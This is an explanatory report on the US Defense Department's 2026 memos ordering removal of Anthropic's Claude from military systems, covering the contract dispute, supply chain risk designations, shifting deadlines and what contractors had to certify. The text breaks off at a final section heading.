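# Deadlines and exemptions in the Pentagon's March 2026 memo on removing Anthropic's technology

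## Why did the Pentagon order Anthropic's technology removed?

On 6 March 2026 Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer (CIO) of the US Department of Defense, ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. Anthropic is an artificial intelligence developer in San Francisco that makes Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn patterns from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks with little supervision. The order followed months of argument over a contract term. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War (DoW), as do the department's official papers.

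### Claude in military systems

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. Both dates come from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

The military mostly got these models through defense contractors, which built Claude into their own products. Claude reached classified networks this way. One of the contractors was Palantir, whose Maven Smart System, a platform for military data and intelligence, used Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed the uses in a statement of 5 March: intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning, cyber operations "and more" (*Where things stand with the Department of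 War*).

The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a direct agreement with Anthropic for two years and up to $200 million, which the law firm Goodwin describes as a deal to develop prototypes. The department also used Claude through other companies' products, and ending the agreement with Anthropic would have left Claude running in those products.

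### The contract dispute

Anthropic's usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with Claude. The military's version was looser than the commercial one, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human oversight.

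In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. (News accounts such as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) give the phrase as "all lawful purposes.") Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

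Amodei defended the two exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, between December and March. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address," and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. A better model would weaken the first objection but not the second, and might make the surveillance problem worse.

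The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a vendor setting the limit. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February. He added that the department had plenty of other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it.

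The Pentagon had become warier of Anthropic after one of the company's executives asked a contractor about Claude's part in the 3 January operation in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question left "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before any designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

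At the end of the 24 February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which could have let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, as Judge Lin later pointed out, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential to national security. On 26 February Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

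### From Hegseth's post to the two letters

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said Anthropic would continue to serve the department for no more than six months while the department moved to another supplier. He also declared that, "effective immediately," no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

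In *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the law firm Wiley saw a tension between the immediate ban and the six-month transition period. Much of the military's access to Claude ran through contractors that bought it from Anthropic, so if those contractors had followed the ban strictly, there would have been little access left to preserve during the transition.

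Lawyers also doubted that Hegseth had the power to impose the ban. Taken literally, it would have shut a company out of defense work for running its customer-service chatbot on Claude. In *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) told contractors on 2 March that the ban appeared to go beyond the statute Hegseth was probably relying on, but warned that the Pentagon might enforce it informally. Goodwin also found nothing in the law to stop a contractor from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

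Negotiations continued. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That same day, Anthropic received two letters from the Pentagon, both dated 3 March, designating it a supply chain risk. One relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law specific to the military. The other relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which applies across the government. Anthropic did not receive the formal determination behind the § 4713 letter until 19 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

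### What the designation means under each law

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that buying from a supplier could endanger government systems. It allows the government to exclude that supplier from certain contracts. In 2010, Congress passed what became § 3252 because it was concerned that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in a preliminary ruling of 26 March.

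Under either law the agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures are "not reasonably available." Beyond that the laws diverge:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The heads of the Pentagon and of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Procurements | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons, and technology bought for them | Information technology more broadly, including subcontracts for an agency's work |
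| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required beforehand | Required beforehand, with a chance to respond, unless national security is urgent |
| Court | A federal district court, here in Northern California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days |

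Much the same officials must prepare the finding under both laws. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* (section 4713) calls for a joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs. The Pentagon's rules for § 3252 call for a similar recommendation, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

The most important difference between the two laws is how they word the risk. Section 3252 covers an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system, so to use it the Pentagon had to place Anthropic alongside spies and saboteurs. Section 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, a far wider category that could include a supplier that openly builds limits into what it sells. The California court set aside the § 3252 designation on 27 August 2026. The D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one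 on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### The reasons each side gave

Michael completed the Pentagon's four-page written case on 2 March. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations," and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party." Much of the rest concerned Anthropic's conduct. He wrote that the risk rose when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, rose again when it claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain," and became unacceptable as it took the argument to the press and questioned the use of Claude during a live operation.

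The "approval role" went back to a meeting on 4 December. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic might have seen this as flexibility, but Michael took it to mean that commanders would have to phone a company for permission in the middle of a fight.

The memo's technical argument has held up poorly. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that a model stays fixed once the military installs it, and that the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Judge Lin noted that the government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other AI models. That left the argument that the government could not trust Anthropic, which its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, made to the D.C. Circuit in May when she spoke of a "very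 real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

The Pentagon's more plausible argument is about future versions of Claude rather than a hidden switch, and the majority of the appeals judges adopted it in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic trains its principles into each model, and the military cannot use an old model forever, so it would have to keep accepting new ones from a company whose limits it rejects. The judges added that such restrictions had already stopped Claude, more than once, from doing what government users asked. In one known case from 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

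Anthropic says the government punished it for speaking out. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not particular operations. He had offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and after the letters arrived he promised to provide Claude at nominal cost for as long as the move took and the government allowed. On this view, the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from Anthropic. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendors but found that the wider measures were unlawful retaliation. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the cause was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, and that Hegseth could reasonably prefer "a clean break" to investigating every use of Claude by each prime contractor.

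### Who had to carry out the removal

The CIO oversees the department's information systems. According to Lin's order, the CIO had already supplied a risk analysis and joined the under secretary for acquisition in recommending the designation. The components rank below the CIO and can take Claude off their own networks. They are the Pentagon's major units, such as a military service, a combatant command or a defense agency.

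The Pentagon has less direct control over what its suppliers use. A contracting officer is the official with legal authority to sign, change and enforce a contract for the government. That officer has to give any instruction about Claude to the prime contractor, the company that signed the contract, which then passes it to any subcontractors supplying it for that work. Shortly after Hegseth's post, Goodwin advised companies to ask their contracting officers or prime contractors what was coming, and to wait for a written contract modification before making changes. Davies's memo of 6 March started this process and set a limit of 180 days, close to the six months Hegseth had announced.

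## What does the memo of 6 March order, and whom does it bind?

Davies's two-page memo is titled "Removal of Anthropic, PBC Products in DoW Systems." She addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands, and the directors of the defense agencies and field activities, none of whom are contractors.

CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* first reported the memo and published its pages as images. According to CBS, the memo is dated Friday, 6 March, and reached senior leaders the following Monday, the day Anthropic filed its two lawsuits. A senior Pentagon official confirmed that the memo was genuine. The government later put it into the record of the California case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the memo to 5 March, and the court's August ruling quotes the parts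 about removal and contracts. The wording of Davies's reasons comes from reporters who obtained or saw the memo.

### What the Pentagon's own units had to do

Davies gave the components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks." They also had to take the products off lists and marketplaces through which the department buys technology, where offices could otherwise have ordered them again.

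The memo gave priority to removing Anthropic's technology from certain systems, which CBS News lists as those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), a Reuters report, describes them as systems that support critical missions and gives the first two as examples. Neither report says which of these systems contained Claude, and the list is not evidence that Claude was helping to run nuclear weapons. A source familiar with Claude's military work told CBS News that it mostly sifted large amounts of intelligence reporting, summarizing it and picking out patterns.

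At the time of the memo, the military was using Claude in the war on Iran, according to the same outlet's sources, and no other company's AI models were yet running on the Pentagon's classified systems. Davies ruled out waivers but allowed temporary exemptions, which only she could grant, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances."

### Who notifies and who certifies

Davies extended the ban to every contract with the "defense industrial base," the Pentagon's name for the companies that supply the military. She told the department's leaders to write the restriction "into all current and future contracts." The fullest account of how this was meant to work is in a June court brief supporting Anthropic, which TechNet and three other technology groups filed as Industry Trade Associations (2026). Alper's shorter description agrees with it on the division of labor:

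| Who acts | What they must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Remove Anthropic's products from their systems, networks and purchasing lists | 180 days |
| Contracting officers | Notify contractors of the restriction | 30 days |
| Contractors | Certify full compliance in writing to the contracting officer | 180 days |

Davies told her own officials to pass the restriction on to contractors and collect their answers. A contracting officer does not vouch for what is on a contractor's computers, and if the officer never sends the notice, the contractor has received no instruction under the memo. CBS News and The Hill's *Military commanders given deadline to remove Anthropic products from systems* (2026) are therefore imprecise when they describe the memo as telling companies directly to stop using Anthropic's products on defense work.

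According to the Industry Trade Associations, components also had to confirm their compliance in writing to a contracting officer. That would be odd, since contracting officers work for the components and have no authority over them. Alper mentions certification only by contractors, so the contractors' duty is better supported than the components'.

### From internal order to contract duty

Davies's authority covered only the department's own networks, since a private company's duties to the Pentagon come from its contracts. Her instructions called for the restriction to be written into those contracts, which would have been unnecessary if the memo had bound companies by itself.

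Some contracts already contained a clause that could bind the contractor. The Pentagon's clause for § 3252, DFARS 252.239-7018, goes into contracts for information technology that is part of a national security system or supports one. When the department applies a designation to such a contract, the contractor has to say how it will deal with the risk, and may then have to change its product. But a federal court suspended the § 3252 designation on 26 March, so for the following months the clause for § 4713, FAR 52.204-30, was the stronger basis for binding contractors.

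The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained in March that this clause requires a contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied an excluded product to the government or used one in performing the contract. If it finds one, it has three business days to report it to the contracting officer and ten to report its plans for fixing the problem. The contractor can also ask for a waiver for a particular program. This waiver is separate from an exemption under the memo, which a component has to request.

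These clauses set their own deadlines, so a contractor that treated the memo's 180 days as a grace period could have broken its contract within a week of finding Claude in its work. The Industry Trade Associations complained that their members had to start removing Claude within days or weeks, because contracting officers could demand a statement of compliance under each separate contract. Contractors had a fraction of the half year the Pentagon had for its own systems, even though the groups called the contractors' work an "arguably more complex task."

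Where a contract has no suitable clause, the contracting officer can seek to change the contract. The Air Force Research Laboratory expected to do this, and told contractors in July that it had set an early deadline partly to allow for "any necessary modifications to your contract," according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force had issued its own version of the order in May, which was less than a page long and referred to "the recent directive from the DoW CIO." The laboratory then had to turn that version into a notice its contractors could act on.

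Many companies received only a request from a customer. In July, Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) warned contractors not to treat any such request as "self-executing." Some requests went further than the company's contractual duties, particularly where the contract contained neither clause. The firm advised contractors to ask for the legal basis before making any irreversible change, and to record added cost and delay, which might support a claim for more money. A company could still choose to comply, and many had good reason to, since the Pentagon could quietly give future contracts to someone else.

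In April, General Atomics (2026), a maker of military drones, sent its suppliers a letter that requests compliance with the memo but does not order it. The letter gives the memo's title, repeats the 180 days and states that the restriction "applies to all Defense Industrial Base (DIB) contracts." It then asks suppliers to review the memo and their orders and take "appropriate measures, as needed, to comply." A disclaimer below the signature says that nothing in the letter is "direction or authority to deviate from any of the terms" of any order.

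If a supplier has agreed to deliver software that relies on Claude, the letter pushes it to remove Claude but doesn't permit it to deliver anything different. General Atomics has not agreed to excuse the supplier if the replacement arrives late or performs worse, or to pay for the extra work. The supplier would need an amended order for that. The disclaimer presumably protects General Atomics, because the company can show the Pentagon that it passed the memo on while giving suppliers little basis for billing it.

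The memo still harmed Anthropic, though it placed no duty on the company or on anyone else outside the government. In the California case, the government argued that agencies dropping Claude were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping." Lin rejected this because Anthropic lost a customer when an agency ordered Claude's removal, and she treated the Pentagon's removal of Claude the same way.

The Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude from its own systems. But the government argued that those powers would not be enough when Anthropic is a subcontractor, because the Pentagon then has no contract with it to cancel. This is the best argument for needing a designation, and it concerns the part of Davies's memo that covers contractors. However, Under Secretary Michael had not made this argument in his written case for the designation, and Lin pointed out that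 the ordinary procurement rules also provide ways to handle risky subcontractors.

### Does the stated reason hold up?

Davies wrote that Anthropic's AI "presents an unacceptable supply chain risk" for all the department's systems and networks. She warned that adversaries "can exploit vulnerabilities" in the Pentagon's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter." CBS News and The Hill reported these phrases, but neither quotes her identifying a particular weakness in Claude.

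On a plain reading, this is a warning about outsiders, such as a foreign intelligence service that finds a flaw in Claude and exploits it. Little in the preceding months suggests that the Pentagon was worried about that. In June 2025 it joined in authorizing Claude for the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified work. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he did not say that the models were insecure or open to compromise, according to an account the government did not dispute. A vendor's due diligence report on Anthropic, dated 26 February, contained no evidence of the risks the department later cited. The department also audited the Anthropic software it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions, and Lin noted that the government did not claim to have found any. A general worry about hackers would apply equally to Anthropic's competitors, whose models the government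 conceded were no safer.

Pentagon officials have mostly described a different danger, Anthropic itself. Michael told a podcast that when Anthropic asked about Claude's part in the Maduro raid, he wondered "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight (Fortune, 2026). He took the question to Hegseth, and the leadership realized how much it depended on one supplier with no alternative. In its first court filing, the government argued that giving Anthropic access to its "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure" would bring unacceptable risk into its supply chains, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

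The worry about dependence is reasonable even without any bad intent, since a safeguard that misfires during an operation could leave troops as exposed as deliberate interference would. This worry may also explain why Davies called the risk unacceptable yet allowed Claude to stay in use for up to 180 days, and possibly longer for the most critical work. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the Pentagon cannot call a risk too urgent for a short notice period and then accept it for half a year. That objection is hard to answer if the Pentagon fears sabotage, because the missions that could qualify for an exemption are the ones where sabotage would do the most damage. A gradual withdrawal does make sense if the fear is dependence, but the usual remedy for dependence is a second supplier, and it is not obvious why that would require a contractor to stop using Claude to write or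 test code.

The contract dispute explains the memo's scope better than a technical flaw does. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the argument over Anthropic's two limits became public. Anthropic says the Pentagon never raised a concern during the negotiations that the company might take technical steps to disrupt the military.

The government told the court that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. It also said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by signing. Yet Michael was still trying to reach a deal two days before the date on Davies's memo. It is difficult to see why he wanted a deal unless a signed contract would have made Claude safe to use, in which case the problem was the contract.

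The Pentagon could answer that a supplier willing to accept its customer's terms has less reason to tamper with the product. On that view, Anthropic's refusal was evidence about how its future models might behave, and the D.C. Circuit majority accepted a similar argument. But this is a judgment about a supplier's intentions, which "exploit vulnerabilities" describes poorly. Davies reissued the order in April almost word for word, keeping the instruction to remove Anthropic's products but dropping the reference to "an unacceptable supply chain risk," according to Breaking Defense's comparison of the two memos.

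## When did the deadlines fall, and why did they move?

The Pentagon's components had until 29 September 2026 to remove Anthropic's products. Davies's memo of 6 March (the March memo) had allowed 180 days, which would have ended on 2 September, and Hegseth's post on X had implied a deadline of 27 August. The date moved because Davies reissued her order on 2 April, again allowing 180 days from the date on the memo. Breaking Defense obtained this April memo and was the first to report the new deadline.

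| Order | Start | Time allowed | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post: Anthropic's remaining service to the Pentagon | 27 February | Up to six months | 27 August |
| March memo: notice to contractors | 6 March | 30 days | 5 April |
| March memo: removal and certification | 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| April memo: notice to contractors, if Davies kept the 30 days | 2 April | 30 days | 2 May |
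| April memo: removal | 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory: contractors report their use | 9 July | 23 days | 1 August |
| Air Force Research Laboratory: contractors finish removal | 9 July | 54 days | 1 September |

Hegseth allowed Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for at most six months during the changeover. Contractors got no such period, because his ban on their dealings with the company took effect at once. The March memo's deadline fell six days past the six-month limit, mostly because Davies signed the memo a week after Hegseth's post. The April memo's deadline fell 33 days past it. By the time of that memo, the limit had lost its legal force, because the California injunction had suspended both Hegseth's post and the designation under § 3252. Judge Lin issued her final ruling against both on 27 August, the day the six months would have ended.

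The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Davies sent the March memo on 5 March. If so, its two deadlines fell a day earlier, on 4 April and 1 September. The date on the memo is the better starting point, because Davies counted the period in the April memo "from the date of this memorandum" and changed very little else.

There is no such doubt about 29 September, which is exactly 180 calendar days after 2 April. According to Breaking Defense, an official website for reporting compliance gives the same date.

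### Why Davies issued the order again

If Davies's only substantive change in April was to drop the phrase "unacceptable supply chain risk", the 30-day period for notifying contractors also restarted. Contracting officers had three days left under the March memo when the April memo replaced it.

The California injunction also took effect on April 2, after Lin had delayed it by seven days. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the Pentagon from "issuing or maintaining" any guidance that carried out Hegseth's post or the § 3252 designation. The Pentagon would have had difficulty keeping the March memo in force under that order, because Davies had justified the removal in the language of the designation. In her August ruling, Lin included the memo among the papers "memorializing and operationalizing the designation."

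Lin still left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI providers by any lawful means. If a memo ordered the same removal without calling Anthropic a risk, the Pentagon could plausibly present the removal as a customer's decision to change suppliers.

The government's account to the court is consistent with this. Lin had asked for a report by 6 April on what the agencies had done to comply. According to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026), the government listed a 2 April Pentagon memorandum to senior leadership. The government added that the Pentagon would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers," which closely follows the wording of Lin's exception.

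That memorandum is probably the April memo, since the date and recipients match, but MLex's summary does not give its title or author. The Pentagon could have sent its leaders a separate note about the injunction on the same day. It is therefore an inference that the injunction caused the reissue, but a strong one, because it explains both the date and the missing phrase. A second memo with almost the same text would otherwise be hard to explain.

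Mayrell's (2026) description of the report in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* seems to contradict this. It says the government had rescinded earlier guidance restricting Anthropic, restored access to its products and directed contractors to reinstate its services. It would be strange for the Pentagon to do all that while giving its components a fresh 180 days to remove the same products.

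But Mayrell was summarizing the steps of many agencies, and access was probably restored mostly at the civilian ones. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, announced on 3 April that it was making Anthropic's models available again, as Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The Pentagon could have rescinded the March memo simply by replacing it. A company that sold to both the Pentagon and civilian agencies might still have been told in the same week that Claude was available again and that it had to be removed.

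The California order did not affect the second designation, made under § 4713, which the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend on 8 April. Davies could arguably have relied on that designation to keep the words "unacceptable supply chain risk". By dropping them, she spared the Pentagon an argument about which designation the memo implemented.

None of this required a later deadline. Davies could have kept the original one by writing "2 September" into the April memo. Instead, as in March, she gave components 180 days from the memo's date, which extended the deadline by 27 days. She may have wanted the extra time, but on 2 April, with 153 of the original 180 days left, it was early to conclude that anyone needed it. The extension was more likely a side effect of reissuing the text with so few changes.

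### How the time ran down before contractors heard

When the Pentagon sends an order to its components, each level writes its own version before the order reaches a company. Breaking Defense traced one such path through the Air Force to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which runs the service's science and technology work and pays many companies to take part.

The Air Force issued its order on 21 May, seven weeks after the April memo. If the 30-day notice period still applied, it had ended 19 days earlier. Breaking Defense found no explanation for the delay, and the order is too short to suggest one. Seven weeks later, on 9 July, the laboratory sent industry a notice to "formally notify" contractors of the requirement. The laboratory asked them to find any use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it by 1 August and finish removing the products by 1 September.

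For a contractor that first heard of the order on 9 July, 98 of the 180 days had gone. There were 82 left before the Pentagon's deadline, but only 54 before the laboratory's. The full period divides up like this:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| The Air Force prepares its order | 2 April to 21 May | 49 |
| The laboratory prepares its notice | 21 May to 9 July | 49 |
| The contractor finds and removes Anthropic's products | 9 July to 1 September | 54 |
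| The laboratory's buffer | 1 September to 29 September | 28 |

The contractor got less than a third of the time Davies had allowed. Even if contracting officers had sent their notices on 2 May, the last day for doing so, contractors would have had 150 days before the Pentagon's deadline.

The laboratory wanted its buffer for "administrative processing" as well as contract changes, to be sure of meeting the Pentagon's deadline. This was reasonable, because after a contractor deletes the software, the laboratory still has to collect the reports, chase companies that have not answered, and amend contracts where the removal changes what a company delivers. If the laboratory and its contractors had shared one deadline, a single late contractor would have made the laboratory late too.

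The reissue extended the Pentagon's deadline by 27 days, but the laboratory set its contractors' deadline 28 days before the Pentagon's to leave a buffer. The contractors therefore gained no time from the extension and had to finish one day before the deadline in the March memo.

The 9 July notice told contractors to disregard it if they had already answered "a prior notification", and Breaking Defense concluded that at least some had known of the 1 September date earlier. A contractor told on the day of the Air Force's order would have had 103 days' warning, compared with 54 days for companies that first learned of the requirement from the July notice.

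For those companies the tightest deadline was probably 1 August, which gave them 23 days to find out where they were using Anthropic's products. A company can look up its own subscriptions quickly, but it is much harder to know whether a program bought from someone else sends requests to Claude in the background, since software firms often build on one another's products. The notice also covered anything from Anthropic's subsidiaries and affiliates. Alper reported that Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, had warned in March that contractors might struggle even to rule out open-source code from Anthropic. To answer properly, a contractor had to question its suppliers, some of which would have had to question theirs.

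### Other customers, other dates

The laboratory's dates applied only to its own contractors. In July Mayer Brown reported that agencies, and even offices within the same agency, were setting different deadlines, but the firm did not list them. The Air Force example therefore shows how the time allowed could get shorter as the requirement was passed down to contractors, but not what deadlines the Army, the Navy or the defense agencies set.

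A company that used the same software for all of its contracts with several military customers had to meet the earliest deadline that any office had set, so it could not simply work to 29 September. Prime contractors could also set their own deadlines. Mayer Brown had seen forms requiring subcontractors that found Anthropic's products to commit to removing them by a fixed date.

Others received no date. General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), the company's April letter to suppliers, repeats the 180-day period without giving its start date. It also describes Anthropic's products as an unacceptable supply chain risk, which suggests General Atomics was working from the March memo, even if it wrote the letter after Davies had replaced that memo.

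A supplier could have read the letter as setting a deadline of 2 September or 29 September. If it counted from the letter's date, which gives only the month, it could have reached a deadline as late as 27 October. These suppliers still had at least 152 days' warning before the Pentagon's actual deadline, and could start looking for Claude in their products long before the laboratory sent its July notice.

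### Removing Claude before the courts had ruled

Breaking Defense pointed out that if the government lost in court, a judge could require agencies and contractors to undo much of the removal. That gave contractors a reason to wait, especially if replacing Claude was expensive, but the laboratory's timetable made waiting risky. Lin's final ruling came five days before contractors had to finish, and it left the § 4713 designation in place. The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September, four days before the Pentagon's deadline but more than three weeks after the laboratory's deadline of 1 September, which a contractor that waited for both decisions would have missed.

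The Pentagon itself used the later date. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department was still completing the move on its classified systems. The March memo's original deadline had passed nine days earlier.

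## What must contractors certify, and how much of their business does it cover?

Contractors had to certify in writing that they complied with Davies's memo, but in July 2026 different offices were still sending them different forms. On most of the forms Mayer Brown saw, a company had to confirm that it had no Anthropic products on systems related to Pentagon work and did not use them to perform a Pentagon contract. Other forms covered the whole company. A supplier with several customers could receive several forms with materially different wording in the same week.

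### What the forms looked like

The simplest request was a letter on which the company ticked a box to say that it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products in performing a contract. But Mayer Brown had seen wording so loose that a company could arguably tick either box.

Prime contractors often sent their subcontractors long questionnaires instead. A subcontractor had to state whether it used Anthropic's products, whether anything it delivered ran on them or connected to them, and whether any of its own suppliers used them in that work. It also had to say whether it could remove them completely, and how soon. Some questionnaires covered plans to adopt Anthropic's products. A company that truthfully answered "no" in July and bought Claude for a commercial project in October would not have broken a promise, but it might have had to explain the purchase.

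Other prime contractors wrote their own certifications, and one kind offered only two options. The subcontractor could certify a "verified absence" of Anthropic's products after a comprehensive audit of its internal systems and suppliers, or it could admit to using them and attach a plan to remove them all by a fixed date. Neither option fits a company that uses Claude only for civilian customers, which is legal. The prime contractor has a reason to write the form this way, because it is responsible to the Pentagon for all the subcontractors below it and loses nothing if one gives up more than the contract requires.

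The Air Force Research Laboratory required its contractors to report their use of Anthropic's technology a month before they had to finish removing it. It collected the reports through an online form hosted by Microsoft, which Breaking Defense found was open to the public.

Days after Hegseth's post, the Professional Services Council, a trade group for technology companies and defense contractors, predicted that companies would have to "assess reliance, scrub supply chains, attest to compliance," according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive*.

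### What a signature risks

Many of the questionnaires end with a certification of accuracy that cites the False Statements Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1001. The law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully lie to the federal government about something material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. A subcontractor that lies only to a prime contractor can still break the law if the matter falls within the government's jurisdiction.

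Mayer Brown warned that a "careless or incomplete response can carry real exposure." An honest mistake isn't a crime under this statute, so a company that looked properly and missed something should be safe from prosecution. A manager who signs without looking is at greater risk. Certifying that the company has no Claude "following a comprehensive audit" that never took place is a false statement about the audit, even if the company turns out to have none.

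Contractors also worried about suspension and debarment, which bar a company from new federal contracts, according to one person in the industry cited in Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout*. The person said companies saw routine paperwork turning into "legal traps" because the administration was making its policy demands material to contracts. Debarment can last up to three years. The government normally reserves these measures for fraud and serious misconduct, and there is no sign that it has used them over Claude, but a false certification would give it grounds to do so.

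Mayer Brown advised companies to give a precise answer rather than a convenient one. The answer should name the contract, the clause or directive behind the request, the Anthropic product and where the company uses it. It should also state whether the company uses the product to perform the contract, and how removing it would affect the cost, the schedule or the mission. If the form is too broad, the company can send back a narrower statement that lists the systems it checked and its assumptions. The company may also want to disclose that it will keep using Claude elsewhere and explain why the request does not cover that use.

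A customer can reject a narrower statement. A subcontractor with one large defense customer may have little choice but to sign what it receives, and signing can commit it to more than its contract did.

### Three possible scopes

A company's duties depend heavily on what the ban covers, and officials have described it in three ways:

| Scope | Where it comes from | What a company would have to stop |
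|---|---|---|
| Work on a Pentagon contract | The contract clauses, and most of the requests Mayer Brown saw | Delivering products that use Claude to the Pentagon, or using Claude to do the work |
| All the company's systems | The Air Force Research Laboratory's notice, and some prime contractors' forms | Using Claude at all, including for civilian customers |
| All business with Anthropic | Hegseth's post of 27 February | Using Claude, and also selling to Anthropic or reselling its products |

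The ban on all business had the weakest legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) found that none of the laws Hegseth might have relied on covered purely commercial use, and JD Supra's *Understanding the Potential Anthropic Ban* concluded the same about § 3252. Breaking Defense reported that the government later limited the ban to defense contracts.

The middle scope caused more trouble because it appeared in notices that looked official. According to Breaking Defense, the laboratory wanted its contractors to find Anthropic's products "anywhere in their systems" and remove them completely. The laboratory may have meant only the systems used for its contracts, but a contractor that read the notice literally would have taken Claude away from employees who had never worked on a military project.

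### What the Justice Department told the court

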